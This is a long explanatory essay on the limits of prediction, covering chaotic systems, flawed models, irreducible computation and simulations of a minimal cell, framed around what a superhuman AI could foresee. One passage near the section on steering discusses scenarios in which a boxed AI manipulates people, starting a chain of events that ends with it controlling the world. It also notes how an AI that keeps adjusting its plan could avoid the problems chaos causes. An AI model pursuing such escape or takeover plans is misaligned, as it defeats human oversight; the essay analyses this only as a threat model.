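Data can also show that something is missing without showing what it is. Le Verrier found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than it should, by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and he again proposed an unknown planet. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it did not exist. Albert Einstein explained the extra turning in 1915 with a theory of gravity that replaced Newton's.

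Ecologists have similar difficulties on a smaller scale. *Reply to Ernst and Spaak* (Nguyen, Pomati and Rohr, 2026) defends the LV-map, a method of estimating how strongly species affect one another. Critics had used a three-level food chain to argue that the method can't handle nonlinear interactions, such as when a predator stops catching more prey once it has had enough. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it can, and that the critics got a sign wrong in their calculation. Specialists can disagree even about a three-level food chain, and a cell will be harder to model. Twenty thousand kinds of protein can form about 200 million different pairs and more than a trillion groups of three, although most of these never interact.

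Searching data can't reveal an interaction that never affected anything recorded. The oscillator in *Where Is My Physics Wrong?* showed no effect of its extra stiffening outside the band where the stiffening acted, so a faster computer could not have found it in data from outside that band. The third step of the argument is therefore true almost by definition, but it doesn't show how much more there is to find in the data scientists already have.

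### Can experiments go faster?

Robots can run many laboratory experiments at once, day and night. Suppose a company wants to test how a thousand drugs affect the lifespan of mice, which live for about two years. With enough cages, it can test them all in a little over two years. But if it needs the results of each experiment to design the next, five rounds will take about ten years, however many robots it owns.

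The company could save time by testing the drugs on worms that live for three weeks, or by measuring an early sign of ageing in the mice. Somebody would then have to show that the worms or the early sign are a good guide to what happens in people, which means following people for years. A good simulation might also save whole rounds of testing by ruling out drugs that would not work.

Kelly accepts most of this. He expects a superhuman AI to speed up science, but not to produce results instantly. How long they would take depends on the subject. Gut bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, so a microbiologist may get an answer overnight, while a study of human ageing takes decades. Pure mathematics requires no experiments, so thought alone can be enough.

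Societies are harder to study than bacteria or mice. Nobody can hold the same election twice with one thing changed, and, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, much of the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Researchers can run small trials and compare places that passed different laws, but robots can't speed up that work much.

An automated laboratory supports the view that science is the limit in one respect. It improves predictions by supplying new facts, so it eases a limit on knowledge, even if its robots contain computers.

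### A small error in the rules

The argument so far is about interactions that are missing altogether. A group of philosophers and scientists gives a more mathematical version, in which the modeller's rule is almost exactly right.

To predict the future, Laplace's all-knowing intelligence needs unlimited computing power, exact knowledge of the present and the true laws of nature. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, give it two apprentices who have unlimited computing power but can measure the present only roughly. The Senior knows the true laws, while the Freshman's laws are slightly wrong. Since a faster computer would help neither of them, their predictions are limited only by what they know.

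The apprentices have to forecast the number of fish in a pond from week to week. Let x be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, so that x is always between 0 and 1. The Freshman uses a standard rule, the logistic map:

next week's x = 4x(1 − x)

When there are few fish, their number almost quadruples in a week, and when the pond is nearly full, it crashes. The true rule is

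next week's x = (1 − ε) · 4x(1 − x) + ε · (16/5) · x(1 − 2x² + x³)

where ε is a small number, 0.1 in this example. It looks a lot worse than the Freshman's rule but is nearly the same. If y stands for the Freshman's answer, 4x(1 − x), the true rule simplifies to

next week's x = y − 0.02y(1 − y)

The Freshman's forecast for the coming week is therefore too high, but never by more than 0.005, or half a per cent of the pond's capacity. The two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph.

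Suppose the pond is a fifth full, and that for once the Freshman knows this exactly. For the first week he gets 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. The real figure is 0.64 − 0.02 × 0.64 × 0.36, or about 0.6354. For the second week he puts his 0.64 back into his rule and gets 4 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.9216. The real pond starts the second week at 0.6354, so y is 4 × 0.6354 × 0.3646, or 0.9267. The correction takes off 0.0014 and leaves 0.9253. Carrying on in the same way gives these figures:

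| Week | Freshman's forecast | Real pond | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.272 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.660 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 | 0.256 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 | 0.529 |

By week 8 he expects the pond to be 40 per cent full, and it is 93 per cent full.

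The gap grows through ordinary chaos. Small errors in the logistic map double every week on average, so by the forecast-horizon formula an error of 0.005 takes about 6.6 weeks to reach half the pond's capacity. Miscounting the fish at the start by half a per cent of capacity would have made the forecast about as wrong.

According to Frigg and colleagues, the wrong rule is worse because the usual remedy for chaos doesn't work on it. A forecaster who is unsure of the starting point can run the model from many possible ones and see how often each outcome occurs. In their experiment, the Senior does this with 1,024 starting points consistent with her measurement and sorts the results into 32 equal ranges of fish density. She can't say exactly how many fish there will be, but her probabilities are as good as her measurement allows.

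The Freshman runs the same 1,024 points through his own rule, so he handles the uncertainty about the start as well as she does. His probabilities look much like hers after two weeks and after four, but after eight the two forecasts hardly overlap. By then he thinks the actual outcome is very unlikely and is confident of things that don't happen. Frigg and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,048 different sets of starting points. At eight weeks the two forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far apart as in the original run.

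This is the hawkmoth effect, so called partly because hawkmoths are better camouflaged than butterflies.

### The casino by the pond

The Freshman's four-week forecasts look fine. To test whether he would be safe using only these, Frigg and colleagues have him open a casino where people bet on the number of fish four weeks ahead. He sets the odds from his own probabilities, so if he gives a range of densities a one-in-ten probability, a winning £1 bet pays £10.

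Frigg and colleagues describe nine gamblers who arrive at a casino with £1,000 each and know nothing about fish. One always bets a tenth of his money on outcomes with a forecast probability between 1/16 and 1/8, another does the same for outcomes between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have at least ten times the money they started with, and the other two are broke. The researchers then give the casino £1 million and run it from 2,048 different starting distributions. In most runs the casino goes bust after a few rounds, and it never lasts more than 40 rounds.

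The casino loses because its long odds are sometimes badly wrong. It may offer 100 to 1 on an outcome that is quite likely, and each such mistake is expensive. The Freshman can protect himself by setting a minimum probability for every outcome. With a minimum of 5 per cent, two of the gamblers still make money, and with 10 per cent, one does. At 20 per cent the casino survives, but its forecast is much vaguer, because it never pays more than five times the stake, even on outcomes that are in fact very unlikely.

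Frigg and colleagues say that outside the thought experiment nobody can tell when the model's probabilities are wrong. That seems too strong for forecasts that people make repeatedly. A real Freshman would notice within a few months that his eight-week forecasts were terrible, even if he didn't know why, and a real casino would change its odds. Weather forecasters check their probabilities against outcomes every day. The worry is more serious for a forecast that people make only once, such as a forecast of how a new technology will affect a society that has never had it.

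After 16 and 32 weeks, the two apprentices' forecasts for the pond look alike again, because both have spread out into the long-run pattern of fish numbers, which the wrong rule gets nearly right. Frigg and colleagues warn against relying on this, since two similar rules can have quite different long-run patterns. The climate also has no fixed pattern to settle into while people are changing it.

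### Does the pond resemble anything else?

Frigg and colleagues think that the trouble is widespread. Among their targets is UKCP09, a set of official British climate projections that offered probabilities for details such as the temperature on London's hottest day in 2080. (They add that their criticism casts no doubt on the reality of human-caused climate change.)

Their general argument relies on structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if any sufficiently small change to its equations leaves its overall pattern of behaviour the same. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale proved that some systems aren't structurally stable and can't be approximated by any that are. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone predicting with a nonlinear model should first show that it is structurally stable. They admit they have no rigorous proof that forecasts from an unstable model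 will go wrong in the way the Freshman's do, and they call theirs a plausibility argument.

Nabergall and colleagues object that the name "hawkmoth" wrongly suggests that a lack of structural stability is the counterpart of chaos. In a chaotic system, almost any small change to the starting point grows exponentially. A system lacks structural stability if even one kind of small change to its equations, among infinitely many, alters the overall pattern of its behavior. The definition doesn't specify how large the difference becomes or how soon it appears.

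A frictionless pendulum, for example, is not structurally stable. It swings forever, but the slightest friction would change that pattern by eventually bringing it to rest. If the friction is tiny, though, a model that leaves it out will still predict the next hundred swings very well. The two fish rules, by contrast, have the same pattern in the sense that matters for structural stability, but their forecasts diverge within eight weeks. Both rules rise smoothly from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0, and a continuous relabelling of the fish densities turns the behaviour of one into the behaviour of the other. So whether a model is structurally stable isn't a reliable guide to how well it forecasts.

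Nabergall and colleagues also object that the mathematics covers arbitrary changes to the equations, whereas modellers' mistakes aren't arbitrary. The altered rule in Boffetta and colleagues' example makes almost every sequence settle at two thirds because someone designed it to do that. A climate modeller's errors come from things like clouds too small for the grid, and are constrained by laws such as the conservation of energy. The fact that some changes are harmful doesn't show that her own error is. To find out, she has to vary the doubtful parts of her model in realistic ways and see how much the forecast changes.

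Lam (2021) takes a middle position in *Climate modelling and structural stability*. He grants that nobody can say in general how fast the damage from an unstable structure would appear, or whether it would matter by the end of this century. But he argues that a change of pattern can ruin a prediction even when its rate is unknown, and he wants modellers to check that their results hold under small changes. He considers Frigg and colleagues' demand for a demonstration of structural stability "hopeless" if taken strictly, because it might rule out most climate models.

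Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail. But Lam notes that both sides accept that structural error does real harm in some cases, and that they mainly disagree about how many. Nabergall and colleagues seem to have the stronger case on that question. The pond example shows that a small error in the rules can ruin a forecast that is correct in every other respect, but we have to examine a particular forecast to know whether such an error has ruined it.

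### Two forecasts that lacked the right physics

Nabergall and colleagues' own examples include cases where the structure of the model mattered a great deal, such as the ozone hole. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and over the next ten years modellers predicted a slow loss. But in 1985 three British scientists reported that the springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had already fallen by about a third.

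The models included reactions between gases, but not the reactions on the surface of polar stratospheric clouds that caused most of the damage. A satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software processing its data had marked them as suspect. Existing data could therefore have shown a little earlier that something was wrong, but chemists had to do laboratory work and fly instruments into the Antarctic stratosphere to find the cause.

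Their other example is Hurricane Sandy, which hit New Jersey in October 2012. About a week ahead, the main European weather model predicted that the storm would turn left into the American coast, while the main American model still predicted that it would go out to sea. The meteorologist Nick Bassill later ran forecasts with different combinations of starting data and rules, and traced most of the difference to each model's rule for the effects of cumulus clouds. Many people had blamed the smaller American computers.

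Sandy is a less clear-cut case than the ozone hole. Weather models need a rule for cumulus clouds only because their grids are too coarse to represent individual clouds, so a powerful enough computer could do without the rule. But in 2012 a better rule was already in use on a computer in England.

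## The view that some outcomes cannot be predicted with any amount of either

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an all-knowing intelligence with all the science and computing power it could need. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present".

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an investigation for the research group AI Impacts, disputes the Laplacean idea that a clever enough AI could foresee almost anything. Heninger and Johnson imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory, computing power and reasoning ability, limited only by the laws of physics. They argue that it would still face ceilings, meaning tasks that no intelligence could do well, and that predicting chaotic systems is often one of them.

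People who hold this view argue that Laplace's intelligence would have to know the present exactly, which nobody can. A better forecaster could reduce some errors, such as instrument and rounding errors, but not the uncertainty that comes from the random thermal motion of molecules or from quantum mechanics. In a chaotic system, even uncertainties that small can grow until they affect the outcome.

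### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly this happens in a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. The gap L between any two disks is 5 cm, and the ball bounces between them without losing speed. The rules are so simple that someone who knew the ball's exact starting position could draw its whole path with a straightedge and compass.

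Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference is an angle of at least d/R. A bounce doubles this angle, so the paths leave the disk at least 2d/R apart in direction. By the time they have covered the 5 cm to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

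L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by about five. An initial uncertainty of 10^-10 metres, roughly the width of an atom, grows to only 0.04 mm after eight bounces but reaches 2.4 cm after 12. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path may hit the next disk in the middle while the other misses it. Measuring the starting position ten times more accurately extends the prediction by about 1.4 bounces.

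Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more accurately than the width of an atom. That seems too strict for a pinball, because the principle matters less for heavier objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at about a metre per second, it allows an accuracy of roughly 10^-17 metres, ten million times finer than an atom. Physicists already detect smaller movements than that in the 40-kilogram mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. But the extra accuracy adds only ten bounces, raising the limit on prediction from about 12 bounces to about 22. Beyond that, a full quantum calculation wouldn't help because, as Heninger explains, it would give only the probabilities of finding the ball at different places, and these would soon cover the whole board.

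*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports a similar experiment in which an object's next position is found by squaring its present position and subtracting 1.9. With one step per second and a starting error of 10^-10 metres, the forecast lasts 49 seconds. Making the starting error a million times smaller extends the forecast to 74 seconds. Reducing the error to the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, would only roughly triple the original 49 seconds. Physicists expect their present theories of space and gravity to fail at that scale.

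### Three black holes

Pinballs and one-line rules are toy examples, but the same thing happens when three heavy bodies attract one another by gravity. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (2020), Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen simulated 1,212 triples of equal masses that start at rest. The masses fall together and swing around one another until one escapes for good and leaves the other two as a pair.

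Newton's equations work equally well backwards. The astronomers therefore ran each simulation until the triple broke up, and then ran it in reverse for the same length of time. If the computer's small errors had not grown too much, the masses returned to where they began. The team used a program called Brutus, which can keep about 300 decimal places, and repeated the test with a smaller and smaller error tolerance, ε. The share of triples that failed to return, f, closely followed the line

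log10 f = 0.15 + 0.029 log10 ε

Roughly half of the triples failed when ε was 10^-16, which is about the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic. Halving the number of failures takes about ten more decimal places of accuracy. Some of these simulations took a month.

Boekholt and colleagues then applied the line to three black holes, each as heavy as a million suns and about a parsec (3.3 light years) from the others. A parsec is about 10^51 Planck lengths. At an accuracy of 10^-51, the line implies that up to 5 per cent of these triples would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length. The astronomers call such triples "fundamentally unpredictable".

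The 5 per cent figure applies only to triples with no overall rotation, and it assumes Newton's theory of gravity. Physicists also don't know whether distances below the Planck length mean anything. The practical limit on measurement is far larger than the Planck length. One part in 10^16 of a parsec is about three metres, and a black hole of this mass is about six million kilometres across. Nobody will measure its position to within three metres, and even that would be too imprecise for about half of the triples.

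Other triples are much easier to predict. Trani, Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos*, simulated a million encounters between a pair of bodies and a third. In about 37 per cent of them, slightly changing the starting state almost never changed which body was thrown out. With other set-ups the figure ranged from 28 to 84 per cent. So even in a chaotic problem, a forecaster has to ask which starting states make the outcome hard to predict.

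### Exact rules without a shortcut

Perfect measurements and enough computing power would let us predict a chaotic system that follows fixed rules. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, describes systems that would remain hard to predict even then. He calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do at step one million is to work through the steps before it.

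His examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. In the automaton called rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless all three cells are 1. Starting from a single 1, the rows go 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001, and soon become very complicated.

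Some automata do have shortcuts. In rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. If it starts from a single 1, row 1,048,576 contains exactly two 1s, each 1,048,576 cells from the middle, because that number is a power of two. The pattern follows a simple formula, so anyone who knows it can work this out without computing the rows in between.

Rule 110 is different. The computer scientist Matthew Cook proved that, given the right starting row, it can carry out any calculation that a computer can. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore work for every computer program. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, report the much broader result that a system picked at random from all possible ones is almost certain to be irreducible. But most of those systems exist only in mathematics, and the systems found in nature may not be typical of them.

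Computational irreducibility is usually a limit of computing power, since a computer that runs rule 110 a thousand times faster reaches any given row a thousand times sooner. The limit would become intrinsic if someone wanted to predict the output of the world's fastest computer and there was no shortcut to running the program.

### Questions that no computer can settle

Some questions cannot be answered by any computer, however fast. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose a program could perform this test. Someone could then write a second program that runs the test on itself and does the opposite of what the test predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The test would be wrong about this program, so no perfect test can exist. Mathematicians call such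 a question undecidable.

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that the same difficulty can arise in a model of a single moving particle. The digits of the particle's position represent a program and its data. The forces on the particle are designed so that, as it moves, those digits change the way a computer's memory does, and the particle enters a certain region only if the program stops. So no general method can decide whether the particle will ever enter that region, even if the forecaster knows the forces and the starting position exactly.

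This is a true intrinsic limit, but it may matter little in practice. The particle's position has to hold unlimited information in its digits, and the slightest disturbance would scramble most of them. The undecidability also depends on asking whether the particle will ever arrive. One can find out whether it arrives within the next hour by running the model for an hour. Most questions about AI have a deadline, such as whether it will do a certain job by 2030, so this kind of undecidability doesn't apply to them.

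### Equations that blow up

A simulation can also fail if its equations stop giving sensible answers. Mathematicians wondered for about 90 years whether this could happen to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an initially smooth flow reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

In September 2026 a team of AI agents at OpenAI proved that a fluid's speed can grow without limit while its energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest until a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its energy finite.

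The force in this proof must follow a very contrived formula. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes mathematicians who cared more about a fluid with no outside force, and reports a proof that OpenAI's method could never cover that case. Two months later, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster settled that case with a different method and a great deal of help from AI. The mathematician Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they first used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Computers have checked versions of both Navier–Stokes proofs.

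A blow-up, unlike ordinary turbulence, has no smallest scale, so every grid eventually becomes too coarse. More computing power would let the simulation run closer to the critical moment but never past it.

However, the blow-up doesn't show that real fluids are unpredictable, because they can't move infinitely fast. These equations treat the fluid as continuous and its density as constant. Long before its speed became infinite, a real fluid would start to compress, and the vortex would become so narrow that individual molecules mattered. The equations would then be wrong, which is a structural error, and physicists already know roughly what they leave out.

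Neither proof shows that air around a wing or water from a tap ever behaves this way. In Kovac (2026), *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, the head of a turbulence company describes the effect of OpenAI's proof on engineering as "not much". Engineers have always treated the equations as an approximation that works within certain limits.

### What stays predictable

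Heninger and Johnson accept that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its exact path. For example, Boekholt and colleagues compared their least accurate black hole simulations, with a tolerance of 10^-6, with their most accurate, at 10^-70. The same starting position could give very different lifetimes, but the overall spread of lifetimes was statistically indistinguishable between the two sets.

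Trani and colleagues found a similar result when they reran one set of encounters on a program with a tolerance 10^17 times smaller. The lightest body escaped in 58.26 per cent of the original runs and 58.24 per cent of the new ones. So an astronomer who wants to know how often something happens, rather than what one particular triple will do, may not need extraordinary accuracy.

She does need to understand the system, though. A standard theory of these encounters assumes that chaos thoroughly mixes all the possible outcomes. It predicted that the lightest body would escape in 64 per cent of the main set of a million encounters, but in the simulations that body escaped in only 43 per cent. The theory had left out the regular encounters, which end before chaos can mix the outcomes.

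In some systems, even the statistics are hard to predict. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems whose long-run pattern changes unpredictably, and others that can settle into one of several patterns depending on how they start. Long records of such systems are a poor guide to their future. This seems a more serious problem for predicting societies than for predicting pinballs, since a new technology can change the pattern that past records describe.

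Irreducible systems can also become simpler at a larger scale. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld group an automaton's cells into blocks and look for a new rule that applies to whole blocks. Running the original automaton and then grouping the cells must give the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the new rule.

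Rule 146 shows how this works. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The pattern from a typical starting row looks disorderly. But we can group the cells in threes and call a block full if it contains three 1s. Checking every case shows that a block will be full three steps later only if it and both neighbouring blocks are full now. A run of full blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps. We can then predict, without computing the individual cells, that a run of 101 full blocks will disappear after 51 rounds of three steps, or 153 steps.

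The block rule doesn't show where the 1s are in the other blocks, which is where the complicated pattern is. Israeli and Goldenfeld answer that people usually want only large-scale information. They found such rules for automata of every kind in Wolfram's classification, and even rule 110 becomes much simpler and more predictable, according to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008). This is a good reply to anyone who thinks irreducibility makes science hopeless, but it doesn't help someone whose question is about the details that the grouping throws away. Somebody also still has to discover a grouping that works.

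### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger also concludes from pinball that people can't plan a consistently successful strategy if they can't predict what will happen. Yet he acknowledges that professional players do very well. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball, and avoid the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Heninger takes this as a sign that chaos limits players. His critics think it shows the opposite, because the players get high scores without making the impossible prediction.

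Suppose a player could also watch the ball and nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow only fivefold before each correction, so to keep the ball within a millimetre of its intended path she would need to know its position to about a fifth of a millimetre each time, which an ordinary camera could measure. Without corrections, her initial error would have to be smaller than an atom to keep the ball that close over 12 bounces.

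Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because a small push has a large effect. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to redirect ISEE-3, a spacecraft that was already in space and had little fuel left. Small engine burns and several passes by the Moon put it on course for a comet, which it reached in 1985.

However, steering usually requires repeated corrections. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses stories in which an AI locked in a box says one clever thing to a visitor, who then speaks to someone else in a slightly different tone, starting a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control of the world. Chaos makes such a plan absurd, since errors would grow at every step and the AI couldn't correct them. An AI that stayed in contact with people and adjusted its plan every day would avoid this problem, although people could change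 their plans in response.

People who control an outcome can predict it more easily than observers can. A company that decides to release a new AI model in March can make its own forecast come true, but someone outside the company still has to guess what it will decide and whether anything will go wrong.

### How much foresight does an AI need?

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* defines intelligence by how well a machine can predict and plan for the future. Since exponentially better measurements extend a forecast only slightly, it concludes that machines with vastly more computing power may be only a little more intelligent than people. But a small advantage can have large effects. The paper notes that a trader who can see five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market. A chess player who found a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would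 win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

Many valuable tasks also involve little chaos. An AI that proves theorems or finds faults in software doesn't need to know next month's weather, which nobody can predict in detail more than about two weeks ahead. Chaos limits people too, yet they have travelled to the Moon and eradicated smallpox. To show that AI can't do much better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found most of what is predictable, and the mathematics of chaos gives no reason to think they have.

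The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a narrower argument, discussed by AI Impacts, that intelligence helps more with short-term goals than with long-term ones, where even the best planners rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using specialised AI could compete with a superintelligent AI.

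AI Impacts is sympathetic to the argument but doubts its conclusion. Chief executives may also need charm, for example, and companies may accept a little less intelligence to get it. Intelligence also helps with finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic world, which is hard. Although its investigation looked for ceilings on intelligence, AI Impacts expects chaos to narrow the gap between people and a superintelligence without bringing it close to zero.

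## Simulated cells

The bacterium JCVI-syn3A is a good test of these views because it is nearly as simple as a living thing can be. Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) made it by stripping down the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats and cattle. JCVI-syn3A is about 400 nanometres across, less than a hundredth of the width of a human hair, and has 493 genes. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has more than 4,600 genes for proteins alone.

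In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the whole life cycle of the bacterium JCVI-syn3A in three dimensions, from newborn cell to two daughter cells. Earlier whole-cell models were cruder. A landmark 2012 simulation of a related bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, joined 25 to 30 submodels, according to *Virtual Cells* (2025). An earlier model of JCVI-syn3A treated the cell as a well-stirred liquid, with no differences between one place and another. All of these models use rules written by scientists, unlike the newer "virtual cells" that learn from data.

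### How the simulation works

No single method can simulate a whole cell in a reasonable time, so the team combined four. The Plenty of Room newsletter *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* explains what each method does.

| Part of the cell's life | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking down sugar, making lipids and the building blocks of DNA | Ordinary differential equations | Concentrations change smoothly, as in a well-mixed liquid |
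| Copying genes into RNA | Chemical master equation | Each reaction happens at a random moment |
| Making proteins from RNA, breaking RNA down | Reaction-diffusion master equation | Reactions are random, and molecules also hop around a grid with 10-nanometre spacing |
| Moving and copying the chromosome | Brownian dynamics | Random forces jostle a long chain of beads, each standing for ten letters of DNA |

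The gene for an enzyme that helps make the building blocks of DNA shows how the programs fit together. At a random moment, the simulation copies the gene into RNA. The RNA drifts through the grid until it meets a ribosome, one of the cell's protein factories, which uses it to make the enzyme. The extra enzyme speeds up a reaction in the metabolic equations, so more building blocks become available and the chromosome can copy itself faster. Other equations produce lipids, which enlarge the membrane. The programs exchange results at regular intervals, every four seconds of cell time for the chromosome.

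The team simulated 50 cells. Each simulation took four to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* puts the total at about 15,000 GPU-hours. The real cell divides after about 105 minutes, so each simulation ran 55 to 82 times slower than the real process.

### Inputs and predictions

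University of Illinois News Bureau's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that the simulated cells doubled, on average, within two minutes of the measured time. This is impressive but a weaker test than it looks. The well-stirred model had already come close, with 97 minutes. Breuer, Earnest and colleagues' *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019) puts the real doubling time at about two hours, so the measured time seems to vary by more than two minutes, presumably with the growing conditions. The researchers also repeatedly refined their simulation against experiments, so this was not a blind prediction.

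Some of the simulation's outputs nearly repeat its inputs. The simulated cell takes about 46 minutes to copy its DNA, which agrees with experiments. But its copying speed, about 100 letters a second, comes from a measurement in a related species, although the simulated supply of building blocks can change it. Two copying machines start from the same point and work round the circular chromosome in opposite directions, so copying its 543,379 letters should take 543,379/(2 × 100) seconds, or about 45 minutes. Similarly, the team used microscope images to constrain the cell's growth and learned from them that it divides symmetrically, so the simulated cell's division in half is little evidence that the model can predict how cells behave.

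Other results could more easily have been wrong. The doubling time depends on how quickly the simulated metabolism and protein factories supply new membrane, which involves hundreds of reactions. The simulation also predicts how much cells differ from one another. When a cell divided, each molecule went to one daughter or the other roughly as if by coin toss. If a cell has only four copies of a protein, one daughter will get none in about one division out of eight. That proportion is easy to predict, even though nobody could realistically say which divisions those will be.

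A better test is to change the cell and see whether the model still works. Breuer and colleagues had done this with a model of only the cell's metabolism, which included 338 reactions and 155 genes. They deleted each gene in the model to see whether the cell could still grow, and they disrupted genes in real cells by inserting pieces of DNA at random. Whenever deleting a gene stopped growth in the model, real cells died or grew poorly without that gene. Overall agreement between the model and the experiments was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was a success, but the model left out two thirds of the cell's genes.

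### A force that does not exist

Before a cell divides, the two copies of its chromosome have to move apart. In the simulation by Thornburg and colleagues, they did so only because the researchers added an artificial force of about 12 piconewtons. According to ScienceBlog, biologists don't know how this bacterium really separates its chromosomes, so the need for an added force looks like a clear case of missing scientific knowledge.

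Two months later, Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, found a less mysterious explanation. SMC complexes are protein machines that pull DNA into loops, which helps each copy of the chromosome gather into its own space. The outcome depends mostly on a quantity that roughly measures how much of the chromosome is in loops:

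loop coverage = (number of complexes × speed × time each stays attached) / chromosome length

The original simulation had about 50 complexes moving at 500 letters a second, but each stayed attached for only four seconds, the interval between updates of the chromosome. The loop coverage was 50 × 500 × 4/543,379, or about 0.18. In the new simulations, the copies usually separated without artificial force once the coverage passed 1. Twenty complexes that stayed attached for 100 seconds were enough (a coverage of 1.84). Similar complexes in *E. coli* stay attached for about 65 seconds.

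So the main problem was probably a wrong number rather than an unknown mechanism, but this isn't settled. To reproduce laboratory maps of which parts of the chromosome touch one another, Maytin and colleagues had to keep the complexes attached for 2,500 seconds, far longer than the roughly one minute that experiments suggest.

The simulated DNA also kept clumping together, although real DNA fills the whole cell, and it is hard to tell whether this reflects a limit of computing power or of knowledge. The researchers worked around the problem by temporarily making the DNA three times as thick in each round of the simulation. One possible cause is a lack of computing power. For every two seconds of cell life, the program computes 20,000 steps of 25 nanoseconds each, a total of half a millisecond of movement, so the DNA may not have time to spread out. Computing the full two seconds would take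 4,000 times as many steps.

The other possible cause is physics missing from the simulation, such as electrical forces. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* supports this explanation. If this explanation is right, more computing power would only produce a more precise simulation of clumped DNA.

The artificial force was an obvious patch, but a model's flaws can be harder to spot. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, warn that a model can match the data without containing the right mechanism. They compare two models of the cell cycle in frog embryos, one with 13 adjustable numbers and one with three, that produce nearly the same rhythm. Many different settings of the larger model give a cycle of about 40 minutes, so matching the cycle length is weak evidence that any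 particular setting is correct. Whole-cell models have far more adjustable numbers, and modellers borrowed many of them from other organisms.

Gelens and colleagues accept that this can help forecasting. If the output depends on only a few combinations of numbers, a model can predict it well even when most of the individual numbers are wrong. But the model may no longer predict well after a drug or mutation changes a part of the cell that didn't seem to matter before.

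### Genes that nobody understands

Craig Venter told reporters that "every one of our designs failed" when his team first tried to design a minimal genome on a computer (Science News, *Scientists build minimum-genome bacterium*). The team had left out genes whose function they didn't know. The cell that finally worked, JCVI-syn3.0, had 473 genes, and *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Strychalski, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2016) reported that 149 of them had unknown functions.

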